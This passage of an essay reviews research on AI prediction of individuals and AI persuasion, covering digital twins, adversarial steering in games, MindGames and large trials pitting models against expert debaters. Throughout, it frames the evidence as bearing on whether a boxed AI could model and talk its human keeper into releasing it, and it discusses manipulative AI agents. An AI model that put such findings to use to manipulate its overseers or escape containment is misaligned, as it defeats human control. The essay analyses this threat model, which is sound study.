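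To see how far the two can diverge, write person *i*'s answer to question *j* as μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the average answer to the question and δᵢⱼ is the person's departure from it. A program that knows nothing about anyone can give μⱼ every time. Its correlation with a typical person across questions will be about

√(*V*μ/(*V*μ + *V*δ)),

where *V*μ is the variance of the averages and *V*δ the variance of the departures. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71. Yet the program gives everybody the same answer, so it cannot distinguish one keeper from another at all.

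Average error has the same weakness. If scores for a trait on a five-point scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, guessing the mean for everyone gives an average error of slightly less than half a point, which sounds accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) checks for this by examining people with unusually high or low scores separately. The models inferred personality from people's writing, and they often stayed close to the population average or to their own default guess. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, likewise reports a new study in which digital twins did not reproduce the views of the people they represented.

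These projects compare the twins with demographic guesses or with people's own consistency, so they don't show whether a twin would predict a person's answers better than a friend or spouse would. Eyal and colleagues found that couples were poor at guessing each other's opinions, but those couples answered different questions on a different scale, so their scores can't show whether a twin would do better.

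### Forecasting experiments

Language models do better at predicting how groups respond. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 play many imaginary participants, some of whom saw the message being tested and some of whom did not, and took the difference between the two groups' answers as its forecast. In a 2024 working paper on a slightly different set of effects, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between forecasts and results. In the 2026 version, they describe GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

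That comparison is demanding because pooled forecasts beat nearly all the individual ones in the key-pressing experiment. A model that matches the pool is therefore probably much better than most single forecasters. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, got a similar result from one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4.

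GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at judging their size. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that it estimated the effects in the 70 experiments to be about twice as large as they were. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to the German newspaper taz. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone, so people must still have known something that the model did not. On a further 15 very large studies, some in the field, the model's forecasts correlated less closely with the results, though again about as closely as those of pooled experts. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social-media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still rank existing ones.

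A model could predict results accurately because it has read them. In the 70 experiments, however, GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested current models on results that first became public after each model's cutoff date. She gave the models the registered plans of economics experiments but no internet access, and asked them to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in her sample, though they flagged some in papers she had already excluded because their results had been disclosed earlier.

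The test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, covered 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's error is small, but so are many of the effects a persuader would want to compare. If one message works better than another by 0.05 standard deviations, forecasts this accurate would often rank them in the wrong order.

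Part of the error comes from the experiments, which measure effects only approximately. If *f* is the forecast, *τ* the true effect and *SE* the standard error of the reported effect, then on average

(squared error against the report) = (*f* − *τ*)² + *SE*².

Vivalt subtracts *SE*² where she can, which corrects for reliability as retesting does for individuals. Astra's mean squared error then falls to 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for a forecast that uses the average of the other papers, so Astra removed about 55 per cent of the error that a perfect forecaster could have removed. Two older models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, removed 24 and 54 per cent respectively. More capable models tend to forecast better, but the differences among the recent ones are tiny, and 21 papers are too few to rank them.

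Vivalt compares the models with simple rules, not with human forecasters, and warns that experiments with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. For public events such as those in Sotala's forecasting contest, she cites a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose title says AI models "have likely reached parity" with superforecasters.

This kind of success may come partly from knowledge of how research usually turns out. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found that models picked the right result 81 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for neuroscientists, on questions that often had nothing to do with how people respond to messages. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a fairly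 small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, it matched the spread of human answers 26 per cent better than before this training and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. As with Maia, training on data about people made up for a lack of general ability.

Forecasts are less accurate when effects depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Some of the original interactions may have been flukes, which would explain part of the gap. But a persuader who adapts his approach to the listener relies on interactions, which also make a catalogue of psychology so hard to complete.

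### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and reason from them. The standard test is a story in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. A child who understands false beliefs will say that the first character will look for the object where they left it. Because the story appears in many textbooks, a language model could answer correctly just by recognising it.

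de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On the classic stories the models were almost perfect. They also understood nearly all of a set of stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings. The researchers then wrote new stories that changed a detail, because similar changes had defeated GPT-3 and the published versions might now be in the training data.

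The models handled most of the changes, but nearly all of them failed on two kinds. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu can see where the flower is when he comes back, but Claude labelled the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that he would look on the chest. Every model failed both stories of this type. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. The test used only two stories for each kind of change and had no human group, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures would occur in conversation.

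Claude did worse on the altered stories with its reasoning switched off. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding.

Other tests are harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ExploreToM, on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. Training a model on examples from the test raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, which could mean that the model learned to track beliefs or just how the test's stories work. On another test, ToMATO, strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs. The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models may well do better.

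### What a good average can hide

Predicting how a group will behave can require different answers from predicting what each member will do. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of people accept an offer, a program that always predicts "no" is right about individuals 70 per cent of the time but implies that nobody will accept. A program that predicts "yes" for a random 30 per cent of them gets the total right, but is right about individuals only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Testers who measure only one kind of accuracy can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other. In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* ran under a headline about "predicting human thoughts", but GPT-4 had predicted the overall pattern of answers, not what any one of the 600 would say.

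Like the first program, language models have tended to give answers that vary too little. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reports this pattern in GPT-3.5's answers to psychology studies from Many Labs 2. Such answers leave out unusual people, which matters to a persuader because someone chosen to guard a dangerous machine may be unusual.

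Errors are also more common for some topics and groups than others. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, but much less success on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which appears to describe the same work, adds gender and non-Western settings to the list. Bickley notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples in the 70 American survey experiments. Deciding whether to release an AI system is an ethical dilemma, so the overall 78 per cent may overstate how accurately a model would predict that decision.

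Most of these scores also concern what people say on questionnaires, where their answers have no consequences. Park's interview-based twins reached 0.83 on the General Social Survey but 0.66 on economic games, in which participants decide how to divide or risk money. Even these games are far from real life. An operator may sincerely say on a survey that he would never open the box, but a twin that predicted this answer perfectly wouldn't help a persuader find out whether it was true.

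### Machines against people, task by task

The human comparisons that exist mostly concern groups, and where researchers tested models of individuals they seldom asked people who knew those individuals to compete:

| Task | Against ordinary people | Against experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality scores from Facebook Likes | Above friends, close to spouses | Not tested | Youyou and colleagues |
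| A chess player's next move | Not tested | Not tested, but above the strongest chess programs | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Choices in psychology experiments | Not tested | Above specialists' models | Pirolli |
| One person's survey answers | Not tested, but above demographic guesses | Not tested | *Synthetic Personalities* |
| Effects in American survey experiments | Level with pooled forecasts | Not tested | Ashokkumar and colleagues |
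| Effects in very large studies | Not tested | Level with pooled experts | Ashokkumar and colleagues |
| Effects in new economics experiments | Not tested, but above simple rules | Not tested | Vivalt |
| Public events | Above | About level with superforecasters | Vivalt |
| Classic false-belief stories | Near-perfect scores, so at least level | Not applicable | de Haan and colleagues |
| Beliefs of characters in dialogue | Below, for older models | Not applicable | *Agentic Large Language Models* |

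## Testing whether a better model of a person gives more influence

Good predictions about listeners help a persuader only if they lead him to say something that works better than what he would have said anyway. Researchers have tested whether this happens in simple games, conversations and personalised messages, by giving the same persuader more or less knowledge of his listeners and comparing the results.

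### Steering players in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program, the adversary, that steered people without using any words. They first recorded hundreds of people playing one of three simple games under ordinary conditions, and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from the earlier ones. They then trained the adversary against this network, which let it practise for far longer than any volunteer would have tolerated. The adversary controlled what happened in the game, and earned points when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, new people played against it. In two of the three games, the network summarised each person's choices so far, and the adversary used this summary to decide what to do next.

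In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to put the same number of smiley faces, 25, behind each square. The 157 new players still chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from equal rewards. The adversary achieved this mainly by placing the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of them went unseen.

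The second game had 350 rounds. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the rounds. The adversary could only choose when the rare symbols appeared. It placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In this game the adversary received no information about the person playing, so a model of people in general was enough to increase errors.

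In the third game, which was about trust, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could hand some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. A version of the adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid large amounts at first, cut repayments sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. A second version, trained to equalise the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

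Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard mathematical account of how people learn from rewards, and tried it on the network that imitated real players. This adversary got the target chosen 58 per cent of the time, while the one trained on that network reached 76 per cent. If influence is measured as the amount above 50 per cent, the adversary trained on the worse model had about a third as much. Both figures come from simulated players, however, and real people were harder to steer than the simulation predicted.

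Simple games make it easier to steer people. In the first game, players chose between two squares, with no strong reason to prefer either and nobody to consult. The adversary controlled everything they learned about the squares. Hundreds of earlier players had faced the same choices, so the network had plenty of relevant records to learn from. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that the adversary may push people into situations that never arose in ordinary play, where the network's predictions are poor. A persuader trying to get an unusual decision from someone would face this problem constantly.

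The closest later test used the same kind of two-option game. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than psychological principles. Teams designed schedules of rewards using one approach or the other. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports the outcome. The mathematical models won, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*. This supports the idea that better prediction gives more control, and it adds a comparison with human designers that the 2020 experiments lacked. But the competition did not test a trained adversary again, and its task was just as artificial.

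### MindGames

Conversation gives a persuader many more options, some of which require no model of the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a task called MindGames to separate these from the options that do require one. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, four of which the target doesn't know.

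Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust, and at first prefers proposal C. The persuader wants A. He should mention that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If he also mentions that B increases both speed and trust, the target will choose B. In every game, two facts help the persuader, two ruin his chances and five make no difference. If he reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating himself, his chance of success is

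*P* = (7/9)ⁿ [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result peaks at only 7.5 per cent, with six facts, so talking a lot is a poor strategy against a target who weighs every fact correctly.

In the revealed condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the hidden condition, he had to find out by asking or inferring. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, in three experiments. The first used a program as the target. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and it changed its choice only when the facts justified doing so. In the second, human targets played a role with assigned values, and in the third they used their own. These are the shares of games in which the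 target chose the persuader's proposal:

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 was very good at using information about the target's mind but bad at obtaining it. In the hidden condition, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the target knew or wanted and revealed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, often including some that ruined its chances of persuading the target. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of "planning theory of mind", the ability to work out how to change someone's beliefs or wants so that they make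 a particular decision. They accept that poor memory or planning could also explain the failure, and that the program's terse replies may have confused a model used to more natural conversation.

With human targets and hidden information, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although it asked less than one question per game on average. This was partly because people volunteered what they knew and wanted, and partly because they responded to arguments the program would have ignored. For example, o3 told someone who valued safety that tight controls often hide problems. To check this explanation, Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to the same disclosures. In the second experiment's hidden condition, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in 2 per cent of games, while the human targets chose it in 51 per cent.

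The human targets chose sensibly. In the second experiment, they never chose worse, by their assigned values, than the program would have from the same disclosures, and in 19 per cent of games they chose better. In another 20 per cent, they chose a different proposal from the program's that looked equally good. The program always kept its first choice when two proposals were tied, but people may have gone along with the persuader because they lost nothing by it. We can learn little from that kind of success about a keeper who thinks that opening the box would be a disaster.

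The results also give some support to the idea that knowing the listener helps. When o3 could see the survey answers of people using their own values, its success rate rose from 43 to 94 per cent. But these figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included games they had excluded. With or without those games, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders when the answers were visible. A machine may therefore gain more than a person does from the same information about someone, even if it is worse at gathering that information. Newer models may also ask better questions than o3 did.

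General knowledge of persuasion techniques may add less influence than knowledge of the particular person. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed decisions with an AI agent that was either neutral or trying to manipulate them. In emotional decisions, 42.3 per cent of those who talked to the manipulative agent moved towards a harmful option, compared with 12.8 per cent of those who talked to the neutral one. A manipulative agent that was also given explicit psychological strategies did no better, at 41.5 per cent. The model had probably already learned such techniques from its training text, so the experiment does not show that they are useless.

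### Personalised messages

The best-known evidence that personalisation works comes from advertising on Facebook. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) inferred people's personalities from their digital traces and matched advertisements to them, for example by writing different ones for introverts and extraverts. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the experiment involved over 3.5 million people. According to the British Psychological Society, people clicked on matched advertisements up to 40 per cent more often than on mismatched or unpersonalised ones, and bought the product up to 50 per cent more often. These are relative increases, so if two people in ten thousand would otherwise have bought the product, a 50 per cent increase would bring the number to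 three.

Critics objected that Facebook had not assigned users to the advertisements at random. Its system shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, so the matched versions may have reached more willing buyers. The researchers replied that this was extremely unlikely to explain a consistent pattern across several studies with different methods. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that the platforms' own tests for comparing advertisements still have this flaw. Whether sales rose because of a better message or better-chosen customers may not matter to an advertiser, but it matters to someone trying to persuade one particular keeper, because he cannot choose a more willing listener.

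A randomised experiment avoids the problem, and *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports one. The researchers collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some participants saw a message that used up to nine of their own attributes, some saw one written for attributes they did not have, some saw a generic message, and a control group saw no message.

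The generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points on average, the correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and the wrongly targeted ones by 3.12. The difference between the generic and correctly targeted messages could easily be chance. The wrongly targeted messages did significantly worse than the generic ones, so a message based on a false model of the listener can persuade less than one based on no model. Targeting with nine facts about the listener was not detectably more persuasive than targeting with one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that targeting may not have helped because the best arguments appeal to most people, or because GPT-4 relied on stereotypes of groups such as Democrats.

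Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, argued that the messages were not personal enough and that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with the first point but disputed the second, because party, race and age strongly affect political views and campaigns can obtain this information. They also expect that other methods may find an advantage for personalised messages. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither customised messages nor conversations that encouraged people to think about the issue were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

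A 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues appears to contradict these results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as showing that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent over a persuader with no personal data. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of persuasion to 64 per cent, or a 10 per cent chance to 17 per cent. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the finding as GPT-4 outperforming human debaters when it had demographic information. If the comparison was with human debaters, the 81.2 per cent includes any advantage GPT-4 already had over people, as well as any gain from the information.

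Some other positive results depend on what people say about a message. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an advertisement written for extraverts, but they did not have to buy the phone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that participants judged political advertisements more persuasive when they were matched to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that this advantage persisted after a warning, but this result also concerned participants' judgements. People can judge an advertisement persuasive without changing their opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* describes studies of conversations about charity in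 which changing the AI's style affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

The 2026 trials have not settled whether a better model of a person gives more influence. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did across levels of personalisation, which suggests that their advantage does not depend on knowing the recipient. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how strategies were related to changes in opinion, with a coefficient of 0.08 for tailored messages and 0.38 for calls to action. These are associations, so tailoring could look less effective than it is if models tailor their messages most to stubborn listeners.

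### What better prediction is worth

A simple calculation shows why personalisation may add little even when the persuader's predictions are fairly good. Suppose he has *k* messages that work equally well on average, but the effect of each varies from person to person with a standard deviation of *σ* percentage points. He predicts how each message would affect this listener, and his predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. A message whose prediction is *z* standard deviations above average will then, on average, have a true effect *rσz* points above average. He sends the message with the highest prediction. If *m*(*k*) is the average height of the largest of *k* independent draws from a standard bell curve, his expected gain over picking a message at random is

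gain = *r* × *σ* × *m*(*k*).

For ten messages, *m*(*k*) is about 1.54. If *σ* is 2, a persuader with *r* = 0.3 gains 0.9 points and one with *r* = 0.6 gains 1.8. Perfect prediction would gain 3.1 points, which is the most that any persuader, however intelligent, could gain with those ten messages. The gain grows slowly as the persuader writes more messages. With a hundred, *m*(*k*) is about 2.5, and the persuader with *r* = 0.6 gains 3 points.

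The formula probably overstates the value of personalisation, because some messages are better than others for almost everyone. Suppose the messages' average effects also vary, with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the persuader knows these averages. Choosing the best message for each listener then gains

*m*(*k*) × √(*τ*² + *r*²*σ*²)

over a random choice. If *τ* and *σ* are both 2, sending everyone the message with the best average gains 3.1 points with no knowledge of the individual. Personal predictions raise this to 3.2 points if *r* is 0.3 and to 3.6 if *r* is 0.6. A trial that compared personalised messages with the best generic one would then be looking for a difference of half a point at most. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting half a point would take about 39,000 people in each group, far more than Hackenburg and Margetts had. Their result is therefore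 compatible with a small benefit from targeting.

Both formulas assume that the effects follow a bell curve and are independent from one message to the next. Ten versions of the same argument would offer less choice than ten different arguments. The formulas also assume that tailoring does not make a message worse in other ways, for example by stereotyping the reader. The value of *r* is particularly uncertain because nobody can observe a message's effect on one person, which is the difference between what they think after reading it and what they would have thought without it. A digital twin can predict someone's opinions well and still be poor at predicting what would change those opinions.

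The value of 2 for *σ* is also an assumption. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages move different demographic groups broadly similarly, which is a reason to expect *σ* to be low. But people within a group may still respond very differently. If an experiment's published results include only averages, an effect of five points could mean that everyone moved by five points or that one person in twenty changed their mind completely.

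Suppose that each of ten arguments completely convinces one keeper in ten and has no effect on the rest. One keeper might respond to an appeal to his sick child and another to a grievance against his employer. On a scale from 0 to 100, *σ* is then 30 points. If the arguments work independently, 65 per cent of keepers would be convinced by at least one. A persuader who could identify that argument for each keeper would convince all of them, while one who chose an argument at random would convince 10 per cent of all keepers, so good prediction would add 55 percentage points.

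A persuader with no model of the keeper could also reach 65 per cent by trying all ten arguments in turn, if failed attempts didn't hurt its chances. Predicting which argument would work would matter much more if the keeper ended the conversation after the first failed attempt, or became suspicious and reported it.

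## Measuring AI persuasion against experts and across levels of capability

A person typing needs a long time to try one argument after another on the same listener. A language model can write a paragraph of evidence in seconds, so it might be more persuasive than a person without understanding the listener any better. Several large trials bear on this, some comparing models with skilled humans and others comparing weaker models with stronger ones.

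### Debaters and canvassers against machines

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had also led the earlier trial of targeted political messages. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI persuaders were frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

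In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals, each worded to include a drawback. One was that Britain should remain a monarchy, despite the expense to taxpayers and the lack of an elected head of state. Listeners rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. They could leave after the second turn, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final opinions, adjusted for their initial opinions.

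The experts had good conditions. They could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week's notice of the issues. They moved opinion by about seven points, while the AI moved it by about 13. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the AI's lead at about five points over both debaters and canvassers.

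The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments, with professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so Claude was more than three times as effective. This ratio is sensitive to small changes in the canvassers' effect. If they had raised donations by 10 pence, Claude would have been about twice as effective.

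These results go beyond most earlier ones. Tadepalli cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied widely among those studies, depending partly on the model and on whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Speed or insight

The second experiment tested why the AI won. The researchers gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own records and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI still beat the debaters after the coaching.

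The researchers also slowed the AI down. In the first experiment, the debaters had written about 51 words per message and taken about 92 seconds over each. A constrained AI now had to match both averages. Because the models did not reliably obey a word limit, the researchers reset the target length each day, using

*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*),

where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the sample already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words over the first half of the conversations, its target for the second half would be 41.

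The coached debaters tied with this slower AI. The constraint cut the number of checkable factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about seven points, and they found it more human. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no further advantage from being an AI.

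If the AI had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, it should have written a more persuasive 51 words. The tie suggests that it was about as persuasive per word as a coached expert, and that it otherwise won by producing more words. In Vinge's terms, it was more like a faster mind than a greater one. But it also needed knowledge, since few people could think of 37 relevant facts about the monarchy even if they could type as fast as the AI.

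The test does not rule out that the AI has superior insight, because a short message gives a persuader little room to show it. The debaters had also learned from the AI's suggestions, so they may have tied with it partly by copying it. And because the constraint changed length and speed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

The chat software also made it harder for people to keep up. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so nobody could paste in a prepared answer, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The debaters produced 51 words in 92 seconds, or 33 words a minute, while people commonly speak at well over 100. They could deliver far more in a spoken conversation, and the machine could not talk much faster without becoming hard to follow. Its lead might therefore be smaller face to face, though a keeper who talks to a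 boxed machine through a text terminal would face it in the medium where it is strongest.

More speed would bring diminishing returns. The average effect rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each equal gain requires multiplying that number by the same factor. Going from 12 to 37 claims roughly triples the number, so to gain as much again, the AI would need about 114. It would have to make more than eight claims for every minute of a 14-minute chat, and the other person would have to read them all.

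### Larger models and single messages

Two trials measured how persuasion changes as models grow. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first. The researchers had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues, and showed them to some of the trial's 25,982 participants. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, according to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works. The sizes of the largest models were secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters.

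A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters added 1.26 points (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.87), or about 0.9 points per doubling and 2.9 points per tenfold increase. A logarithmic law has no ceiling, but each further 2.9 points requires ten times as many parameters.

The researchers nonetheless expected persuasiveness to reach a ceiling soon. They scored the messages on features such as length, readability, and moral and emotional language. Only "task completion", meaning that a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, reliably predicted persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, they could no longer detect any benefit from model size. Small models often failed at task completion, but the best models already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive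 by improving at it.

Direct comparisons also suggest that the gains were shrinking. The fitted line predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points. But the two frontier models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and no model significantly beat messages written by the researchers. However, scores for single models are noisy, and tests did not detect a bend in the line.

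### Conversations, training and prompts

The second trial tested conversations, which may give a capable model more chances to show its ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to British adults about 707 political issues, with 76,977 people taking part. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41 per cent) more in a chat than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 52 per cent more.

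The researchers measured a model's scale by the computing power used in its initial training. A tenfold increase in scale added 1.59 points across all models. It added 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, which is the cleanest estimate because those models differed in little else. Among models whose developers had trained them for conversation, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.32 points, which could easily be chance.

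Later training could affect persuasiveness more than scale does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, although both were thought to have used the same computing power in initial training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, achieving that gain through scale alone would take about 160 times as much. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. OpenAI had not published what it changed.

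Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. A second method used a "reward model", a separate program that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener most. This added 2.3 points to the open models' effect. The effect of a small model, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with that of the older GPT-4o.

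This method is the best-of-several choice from the earlier calculation of the value of prediction. In that calculation, choosing helps less when the candidates are similar, which may be why frontier models gained less from the method, only about 0.6 points. Telling the program about the listener added even less, 0.4 points on average.

A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, or 27 per cent more. Two well-regarded techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and first drawing out the listener's own views, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Later tests of frontier models suggest that relying on facts is not the best approach for every model, since a similar instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive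 but made GPT much less persuasive.

Across the eight kinds of instruction, each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effect across all conditions. Models could therefore become more persuasive by making more of these claims, without any new knowledge of psychology.

They also became less accurate. Of 466,769 claims, 81 per cent were mostly accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large open model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Accuracy may fall because a model that makes many claims runs out of accurate ones.

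Combining the most effective choices gave the largest effects. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially opposed the proposal. Under these conditions, about 30 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate.

### Carrying the slope forward

The published slopes allow a rough forecast. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds *s* points, then multiplying computing power by *C* adds

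gain = *s* × log₁₀ *C*,

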